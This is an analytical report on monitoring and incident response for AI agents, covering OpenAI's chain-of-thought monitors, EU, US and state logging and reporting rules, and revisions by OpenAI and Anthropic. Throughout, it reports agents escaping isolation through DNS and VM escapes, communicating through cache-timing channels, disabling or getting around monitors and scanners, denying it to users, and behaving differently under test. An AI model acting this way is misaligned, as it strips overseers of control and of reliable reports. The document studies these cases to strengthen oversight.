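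When a training sample sets off a monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, because lowering a model's reward when a monitor flags its chain of thought would carry the same risk as grading the chain of thought directly. The monitors run separately from the training process so that training doesn't have to wait for each investigation.

A model may then be rewarded for behaviour that the monitor flagged. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines from September, which address this by recommending graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment but cannot see the model's reasoning. These graders should work when the misconduct is visible in the agent's actions, but they will miss misconduct that shows only in its reasoning.

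Some pressure on the model to hide misconduct may remain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. If developers repeatedly abandon runs with many flags and keep those with few, they may select for models that hide misconduct as well as for models that avoid it. This pressure is much weaker than that of a reward, because it comes from a few decisions about whole runs rather than from millions of samples.

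Training could have a similar effect on probes if it changed the activations they read. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also tested low-compute probes backed by larger models, but to detect misuse by customers. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of those papers, notes that neither system deals with models that learn to evade probes through reinforcement learning. The two companies' results support the basic design but don't show whether OpenAI's agents could learn to evade it during training.

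### A replay and a real detection

In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to step in.

In the actual incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first data left Hugging Face's servers. The replay's 30-hour margin probably starts from a later event, such as an agent's escape from its virtual machine on 9 July. If so, the published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have flagged the earlier internet access.

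A replay of a known incident is weak evidence about new ones, since OpenAI's engineers could adjust the system, deliberately or not, until it caught the agents. The recorded agents also could not react to being monitored, and many of them had described their plans unusually openly. A replay doesn't test whether a person would have answered the page and stopped the run. Even without these problems, one success in one attempt gives a 95% lower confidence bound on recall of only 5%. OpenAI could get better evidence by having one team build a monitor without access to an incident and another team test it on that incident.

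The September case is more convincing because nobody had prepared the monitors for it. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Because 20 September was a Sunday, the quick human response suggests that round-the-clock paging for frontier training works. It doesn't show how quickly people would respond for workloads that page them only on weekdays. It is also a single case, which came to light because the monitors caught it. If they missed another crossing that month, OpenAI may not know about it yet.

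Both results come from OpenAI, as do the March figures, the paging times and the estimate of compute costs. The company says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases than those based on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. It acknowledges that Sol did better partly because the instructions were written with Sol in mind. Its October post gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell whether the Sol monitors found 60% of cases or 95%.

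METR and Redwood Research provide the main outside evidence, but they tested the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion. OpenAI could also remove information it considered confidential from their summary. The company says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), published in November, proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test specific claims about its monitoring. The first pilot is with OpenAI. The claims include that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Testing these claims separately is sensible because evidence for one may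 be useless for another. The September detection, for example, supports the claim about detection but is weak evidence of full coverage.

### Checking that the monitoring is on

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two agents weakened misalignment monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that one of them denied doing so when its user asked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

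For a model like Astra, fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitors miss more misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and its other tests support that interpretation. But if the monitors' recall for Astra were half their recall for Sol, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

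OpenAI can partly compensate by relying more on tool actions and network logs, which don't depend on what the model writes down. It describes alignment as the main layer of protection and monitoring as an additional one. The company also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, so that missing a warning does less damage.

For agents that weaken their own monitoring, the defence is to treat "monitoring is on" as a limit like any other. It needs a precise condition, an independent record and a response. For each workload *w*, the condition could be:

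running(*w*) and uses-tools(*w*) ⇒ the monitor has received every model call that *w* made up to five minutes ago

The monitor can't check this by itself, because it doesn't know about calls that never reached it. The infrastructure that runs the models does have a record of every call, since it had to answer each one. A small program can compare the two counts:

| Workload | Calls the infrastructure answered | Calls the monitor received | Response |
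|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,400 | 12,400 | Continue |
| B | 8,000 | 7,200 | Pause and find the missing 10% |
| C | 950 | 0 | Stop |

A simple test of whether the monitor is running would catch the problem in workload C but miss the one in workload B. Comparing the counts would catch both, and might have revealed the gap in Codex coverage months before outside testers did. The comparison doesn't show whether an alert would reach anyone, so each kind of workload also needs planted events to test that.

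The program, its settings and the list of people who receive alerts all have to be outside the agents' control. The check should not rely on an agent's own statement that monitoring is on. It also has to be applied separately to every new workload, because OpenAI found that the monitoring gap was in the workloads its agents launched, while the agents themselves were still monitored.

OpenAI already required all internal Codex use to go through Auto-Review, which reviews agents' actions, and has now given the reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for each category of workload, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the monitoring is adequate. Workloads that don't meet this requirement would stop automatically.

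Auto-Review acts earlier than a comparison of counts, because it can block a change before any work goes unread. But if it misjudges a change, the change goes through. OpenAI rated neither of the two cases at the severity that pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. Comparing counts is a good second check because it requires no judgement about an agent's intentions or the seriousness of what it did.

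The main drawback is that a fault in the monitor could stop thousands of harmless workloads at once. A pause that saves the state of each run does less damage than a shutdown, and a grace period of a few minutes would avoid most false stops. Teams will still ask for exceptions when a deadline is near. OpenAI should allow only a named person outside the team to grant an exception for a fixed period, and the infrastructure should reinstate the pause when that period ends.

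## What law and official guidance require to be recorded

OpenAI set its own rules for monitoring its agents and can relax them at any time. Laws are harder to relax, but they cover fewer systems or kinds of event. The EU AI Act requires logs for certain uses of AI, and California and New York require reports of a few kinds of very serious incident. The US government's most detailed guidance on monitoring agents, published in October 2026, is voluntary.

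### A recruitment system under the EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes a typical recruitment agent, which screens CVs against a job's requirements, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and drafts rejection emails. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells such a system is its provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

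These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

Suppose a provider sells its recruitment agent to 20 employers in several EU countries and updates the model on 1 March 2028. Before the update, the agent passes about 30% of both men and women on to a recruiter. Afterwards, it passes on 30% of men and 18% of women, because the new model gives more weight to unbroken employment and marks down people who took parental leave.

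Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has three purposes:

- to identify situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which it has undergone a "substantial modification"
- to support the provider's monitoring after sale
- to let deployers monitor the system in use

For the first purpose, the recruitment log should at least record that the model changed on 1 March. For the other two, it should record what the agent decided about each application.

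Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that keeps only the minimum could delete the entries for 1 March on 1 September. If an applicant rejected that day in March complains in October, the employer may have no logs left to check. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still read how the agent was meant to work long after the logs were deleted.

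Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the agent may endanger applicants' rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the agent. The employer doesn't need proof, but a single employer might not see much to worry about. If 50 men and 50 women apply in March and the agent passes 15 men and 9 women, the gap in pass rates is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 29, so it could easily be chance.

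Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers. Across all 20 employers, the agent passed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The gap is still 12 percentage points, but the interval now runs from about 8 to 16 points, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. The provider can pool the results this way only if the employers' logs use the same fields and it has arranged to receive them.

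Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would cover unlawful discrimination in hiring. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. This shortens to ten days for a death, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can include a breach that harms people in several member states. The two-day limit might therefore apply to this provider.

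Suppose the provider's analysts see the combined figures on 10 April. It would have to report by 25 April at the latest, or by 12 April for a widespread infringement. Its lawyers might argue that unequal pass rates are not yet an infringement, since EU law allows some practices that disadvantage one group if they are a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Settling that could take months, so the provider would be safer sending an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause, and it should save a copy of the March model before trying to fix it.

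### What a compliant log could miss

The agent's log for the morning after the update might look like this:

| Time | Application | Model version | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | 4471 | 5.0 | 71 | Passed to recruiter |
| 09:14 | 4472 | 5.0 | 58 | Rejected |
| 09:15 | 4473 | 5.0 | 59 | Rejected |

The log automatically records the model version and every decision. It would probably meet the literal requirements of Article 12, but nobody could use it to find the problem, because it doesn't show which applicants were women. It also doesn't show why application 4472 scored 58, whether a recruiter later reversed the rejection, or whether the software dropped some CVs before scoring them.

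A strict regulator could reasonably object that this log fails the first purpose because it doesn't help anyone identify a risk to fundamental rights. The provider could answer, with good reason, that the legislators evidently chose not to require particular fields for recruitment systems. Article 12 lists none for them, but it does list minimum fields for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those fields include the period of each use and the people who verified a match.

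Recording the applicant's sex in every entry would expose the gap but reduce privacy. Ethnic origin would be harder to record, because the GDPR gives it special protection. The AI Act lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An employer could, for example, ask applicants for these details in a voluntary survey, store the answers separately under a code, and let a small team compare pass rates without giving recruiters access to the answers.

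Even that would show only the gap, not its cause. To find the cause, the provider could run the same old applications through the model versions from before and after the update, then change the employment gaps in some CVs and compare the scores. The provider would need the CVs themselves, which many companies would rather not keep.

Engineers would normally look to technical standards for the missing fields. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted for this purpose, the authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding part of the Act. Nannini and colleagues list two relevant standards. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, supports it. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft that had not reached public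 consultation, and confidentiality rules prevented Nannini and colleagues from describing its requirements in detail. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 was also still marked as a draft. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. If they do, the new start date gives providers about a year to adapt.

### Whether an agent's behaviour can be traced

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes while it is in use. For example, the recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates recruiters liked and gradually come to favour similar people. Its preferences in June would then differ from those in March, but the log would show model version 5.0 throughout.

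The law can require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Without a record of what was in the agent's notes, the provider cannot tell whether the agent adapted as planned or underwent a substantial modification.

The argument fits Article 12 well, because substantial modification is among the things a log must help to identify. A log that omits the agent's memory seems to fail that purpose, however many tool calls it contains. The conclusion is limited, though, because drift can be traceable. The provider could freeze the agent's memory, or save each version and record which one the agent used for each decision. Investigators could then rerun March's applications with June's notes. The Act also requires only traceability "appropriate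 to the intended purpose", which is less than a perfect reconstruction of every step.

Tracing an action through several companies may be harder. The recruitment agent may run on another company's model and act through an applicant database, a calendar and an email service. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the employer to keep only the logs under their own control, so both could comply while nobody holds the whole trace. However, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs. A careful provider would use that agreement to obtain the suppliers' logs. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which would at least show which suppliers the agreement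 must cover.

The EU AI Act does not define AI agents, and Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on them as of early 2026.

### The US definitions of a control incident and a near-miss

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is US guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It is aimed mainly at companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Its ten practices are grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

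This guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only those that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, whether they are explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

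The agencies distinguish a control incident, which originates with an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

Applied to events like those in earlier sections, the definitions give some surprising results:

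| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude sends the police a false murder tip | Control incident, if "significant" | It broke an implicit limit on what the test was for |
| An attacker's planted text makes an agent leak files | Cybersecurity incident only | The guidance treats the action as instructed |
| A test has an open internet connection that no agent uses | Near-miss | An incident was reasonably foreseeable |
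| OpenAI's graders receive chains of thought | Neither | No agent did anything uninstructed |

The word "implicit" makes the first classification possible. Anthropic's written bans did not clearly cover the tip, but a reviewer could still call it an incident because inventing a witness was plainly outside the task. But two reviewers may disagree about which limits were implicit. Under the guidance, operators should give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and any restrictions, which partly addresses this problem.

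Operators must also decide what counts as "significant". Under the guidance, they should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but it lists severity scores as an area for future work. Until the agencies develop a common scale, two companies could report very different numbers of incidents for the same behaviour.

### Monitoring four levels and stopping when a monitor fails

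Under the guidance, operators should monitor agents at four levels, according to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review. The model level covers the agent's reasoning and output. The harness level covers the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its calls. The host level covers the machine that runs the agent's commands, and the network level covers its connections.

The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident show why monitoring at one level may not be enough. A monitor on the host could record the command that really ran, and a network monitor could record any connection it made. Of the three sources, only the agent's reasoning might show that the fake was deliberate.

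Because monitors may also be targets, the guidance says operators should keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, test the monitors by attacking them, and assume that any output a monitor reads could contain an exploit aimed at it. During an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. The outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack had no such cross-check.

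Operators should keep timestamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. They should also keep records of rejected actions where investigators need them.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company also needs a policy for shutting agents down when they misbehave, when a monitor stops working, or when someone tampers with a monitor. An operator can't rely on a broken monitor for evidence of misbehaviour, so it should act without waiting for that evidence.

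Before restarting agents, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logging, network allowlists (lists of permitted destinations), shutdown controls and permission limits all work. The National Law Review adds that the operator should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The operator should also test logging separately, because an agent can run normally for weeks while its log records nothing. A replay is a weaker check, because it can show only that the route used in that incident is closed.

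The guidance therefore also involves senior leaders who can refuse a restart. They should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or evaluation starts or resumes, and the operator should document its recovery decision and the remaining risk. That record would show who approved OpenAI's restart in July.

For incidents during training, recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This fits OpenAI's policy of leaving the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a chain of thought. The definition of a control incident leaves out the accidental grading, but the advice on recovery covers the danger it posed.

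### What the guidance leaves out

In a TechRadar opinion piece, Mitiga's co-founder criticises the guidance for leaving identity out of the four levels. Identity records show which accounts, access tokens and permissions an agent used. The co-founder argues that deployed agents act through these, and that the records are valuable because agents don't write them.

The objection is strongest for a company that uses an agent hosted by someone else. Suppose an employee lets the agent read a cloud drive. The agent runs on its vendor's machines and connects directly to the drive's provider, so nothing passes through the company's computers or network. The company can see what happened only in the audit logs of the drive and of the service that issued the permission. A company that followed the four levels literally could monitor all its own machines and still miss every file the agent opened.

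The guidance does address identity, however. It tells operators to restrict agents' access to what their tasks need and to revoke credentials after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance also refers to a federal report on protecting identity tokens. But the author is right that none of this tells operators to monitor identity records.

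He also argues that the guidance neglects the organisations that agents break into. None of the outside parties he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they fall outside the guidance's main audience. The guidance asks developers to notify affected parties, share timelines and transcripts with them, and keep a channel open for outside reports. These steps help a victim once a developer has found the incident, but they don't help an organisation prepare its own logs or remove an agent's access tokens from systems the developer doesn't control.

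NIST plans further work on logging and incident response but has set no deadlines. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change, which could lead to updates to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The work would cover events in a model's life cycle, measurements from running systems, the origin of data and models, and evidence for investigations. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response, perhaps adding a separate part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction rather than an attack.

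According to ExecutiveGov, participants at the workshop wanted records of a system's reasoning because ordinary security tools may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. They also pointed out that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to repeat an incident. The original trace may therefore be the only evidence of what an agent did, so a missing entry is harder to replace than in ordinary software, where engineers can often reproduce a fault from the same input.

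Vendors often hold much of that evidence, and the participants recommended contracts with audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to supply records. Before the workshop, NIST had already heard repeated requests for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, according to its March review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release (NIST, 2026).

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

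California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most capable models. Their deadlines differ from the EU's:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
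| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the Act | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

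Few of the events in earlier sections would clearly qualify. No injuries have been reported from the false police tip or the Medicare intrusion. The OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then denied it comes closer to the fourth category, but it would be hard to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A law can therefore set a short reporting deadline and still bring few events to light.

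The EU and California deadlines also run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they may never start for a developer that doesn't read its logs. OpenAI had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. A 15-day rule covering the case would have required the company to report it by 27 August instead of 10 September, but would not have shortened the weeks before discovery. The EU's duty to monitor systems after sale addresses that earlier delay for high-risk uses. California requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method.

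### The privacy cost of keeping records

The recruitment agent's full log would contain CVs, interview chats and scores for thousands of rejected applicants. A log of office agents can be just as intrusive for staff, because it may show when an employee started work, what she asked the agent to do, and how long she took to approve each message. A manager could use this information to monitor her, even though the log was built to monitor agents.

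These objections are serious. Participants at NIST's workshop recognised the same conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, with some exceptions, use it only for the purpose they collected it for. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law sets a different rule.

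Minimisation means leaving out data that the checks don't need. The company can store a code instead of an applicant's name, or a hash instead of a message. But it is easy to remove too much. The recruitment log above cannot be used to detect discrimination against women because it contains no names or sensitive data. A company should therefore decide which harms it wants to detect before deciding which fields to remove.

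Restricting who can read the remaining records reduces the harm they can cause. A reviewer might be allowed to open the full text of a run only after a monitor flags it, and might need a second person's approval for the most sensitive material. The system should log each time someone reads a record. Managers should not be able to search the log by employee for performance reviews. These rules protect staff only if someone outside the managers' control enforces them.

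The company can also keep the content of messages for a short time and the metadata, such as times, accounts, destinations and rule versions, for longer. US federal agencies already use two periods for their general security logs, which a May 2026 memo requires them to keep searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. Those periods separate fast storage from slow storage, but a company can apply the same idea to metadata and content.

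Suppose a developer deletes content after 60 days and metadata after a year. OpenAI found the Medicare case within 55 days, so the content would still have existed. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days. By then, the metadata would still have shown that a model had submitted a form to the police, but the content showing that it had invented the sighting would have been deleted.

An exception for flagged runs helps. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 859 of 80,000 runs, so the exception would mean keeping the content of about 1% of runs for a year. But nobody had flagged the police tip at the time, so the exception would not have preserved its record. Keeping a random sample of unflagged runs would preserve a few such cases for later study, but it would also mean holding some innocent people's data for longer.

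Even if the company had deleted every message, a year of metadata about destinations might show that an employee used the agent to contact a clinic or a trade union. The company could replace exact destinations with broad categories after a few months, but investigators could then no longer search for a particular website.

Lawyers in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile evidence rules with retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. Otherwise, automatic deletion continues while people argue about how to reconcile them. A company needs a way to suspend deletion for the affected runs as soon as a credible report arrives, and a named person who can end the suspension and delete the data when the investigation closes.

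## How records lead to changed limits

Even with the right records, someone has to report a problem, decide how the limit should change, and later check whether the change worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their own revisions to show how this happens.

### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, because the company did not consider it a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before. After Reuters revealed the episode in early September, OpenAI promised criteria for such cases. It announced them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases.

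Any employee can now flag behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. The safety and alignment teams establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
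|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, for example because OpenAI may have to notify outsiders | None |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a report published by OpenAI covers what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the problem. OpenAI may publish the report before fixing the behaviour so that other developers can look for the same fault.

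The targets are much shorter than OpenAI's earlier delays. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of the six cases. On 25 May, OpenAI discovered that a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission, and published the case 114 days later. On 9 August, it discovered that an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, and published that case 38 days later. If the 12 business days had run from discovery, the second report would have been due by 25 August.

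Like the legal deadlines, though, the targets don't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident, and the most serious cases have no target. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident on the slowest track. Such cases take longer to investigate, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a short first notice.

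Employees can also request disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to disclose. The wiki case shows the risk, since OpenAI's staff had judged that it didn't need disclosing. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until then, the company could log its reasons for each decision not to publish and let an outsider read them.

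### Turning a failure into a standing test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

In one case, an OpenAI model took steps to get around a security scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so. IT Brief New Zealand reports that this led OpenAI to track the direction of whole sessions, because checking only whether each action is allowed can miss a gradual attempt to bypass a limit. OpenAI also changed the model's training after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably during long runs.

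Engineers can turn a failure into a test for every new model by saving the situation that led to it and defining what counts as a pass. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well. A test could give each new model a similar instruction and check that the alerts stay on. The limit also needs clearer wording, such as "a request for fewer messages never applies to security alerts".

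A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, though they are less reliable for predicting how often a model will break a limit in real use.

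### Using flags to change a training run

Flags raised during reinforcement learning help OpenAI decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A change in the number of flags can also prompt an investigation.

Suppose the monitors flag 4 of every 10,000 attempts for a week, and then the rate rises to 20. Engineers can compare attempts from before and after the rise. If almost all the new flags come from one task that accidentally rewards agents for probing the network, they can remove that task and continue. If the new flags come from many unrelated tasks, the model has probably changed more generally, and engineers might pause, return to a copy saved before the rise and alter the training.

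OpenAI's description gives no number of flags at which a run must pause. A fixed number would be crude, since a harmless new task can also produce many flags. But without one, a team under pressure to finish can explain away each increase in flags.

The best-documented decisions followed incidents, and OpenAI has not linked them to a count of flags. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs tested its safeguards and gathered evidence about the model's behaviour. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI decided to start a new run instead of resuming that model's training.

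### How OpenAI came to ban live internet access in training

Hugging Face also led OpenAI to reconsider whether models in training needed the internet at all. The company removed live access for its frontier models and built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages that agents can search and browse. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how a model got out on 20 September through a DNS misconfiguration. OpenAI strengthened the isolation before it resumed frontier training on 1 October.

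The monitors caught the escape quickly, but the response was too slow. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI's August rule gives staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI's review of its records found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. The monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, it had treated an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that the agent had not reached the internet. This was a mistake, because an agent can send a request outside and receive a useless reply.

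| What OpenAI found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| DNS requests could get around the network block | Two independent blocks, either of which should be enough, and a short list of permitted DNS requests |
| Monitoring underrated some DNS escapes | More ways to detect abnormal DNS activity |
| The run continued for about two and a half hours | Revised procedures for stepping in |
| Services with outside connections had weaknesses | Software fixes and tighter network restrictions |

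The last row matters to anyone who builds monitoring because a logging service needs the same isolation as the agents it records. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. It later had its own agents attack these services, and they found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

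OpenAI reports that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They may still have found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. The agents escaped from virtual machines, and they found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

The ban also has drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's rule is less drastic because it isolates only the models, not the researchers. But thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, and each change could open a new connection.

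### What replaced approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's records led it to remove one limit and tighten several others. When Anthropic introduced automatic review in Claude Code as an option, it reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August, users accepted 97%, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

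As the earlier experiment with paid testers showed, a person who approves a command may not have examined it. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which gives the full breakdown of the 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so asking people to approve everything it allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses. People might do better if they saw only a few difficult cases. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

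Anthropic also examined real oversteps that the classifier had missed. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that was better overall.

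Other changes worked better. The classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It is also designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the change, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the classifier 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval, the two modes would have the same rate of harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been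 doing different work.

### When fewer detected crossings don't mean better behaviour

After changing a limit, a company will want to know whether its agents now break it less often. In the running example, agents complete 200,000 runs a year, and the monitor detects 60 crossings of the customer-data limit. Suppose it detects 45 the next year.

To see what could explain the fall, we can assume all the crossings occur in the 50,000 runs that handle customer data. Each row after the first shows a different version of the second year.

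| | Runs with customer data | True crossings | Coverage | Recall | Crossings detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50,000 | 200 | 40% | 75% | 60 |
| Agents behave better | 50,000 | 150 | 40% | 75% | 45 |
| Coverage falls | 50,000 | 240 | 25% | 75% | 45 |
| Recall falls | 50,000 | 200 | 40% | 56% | 45 |
| Fewer risky tasks | 37,500 | 150 | 40% | 75% | 45 |

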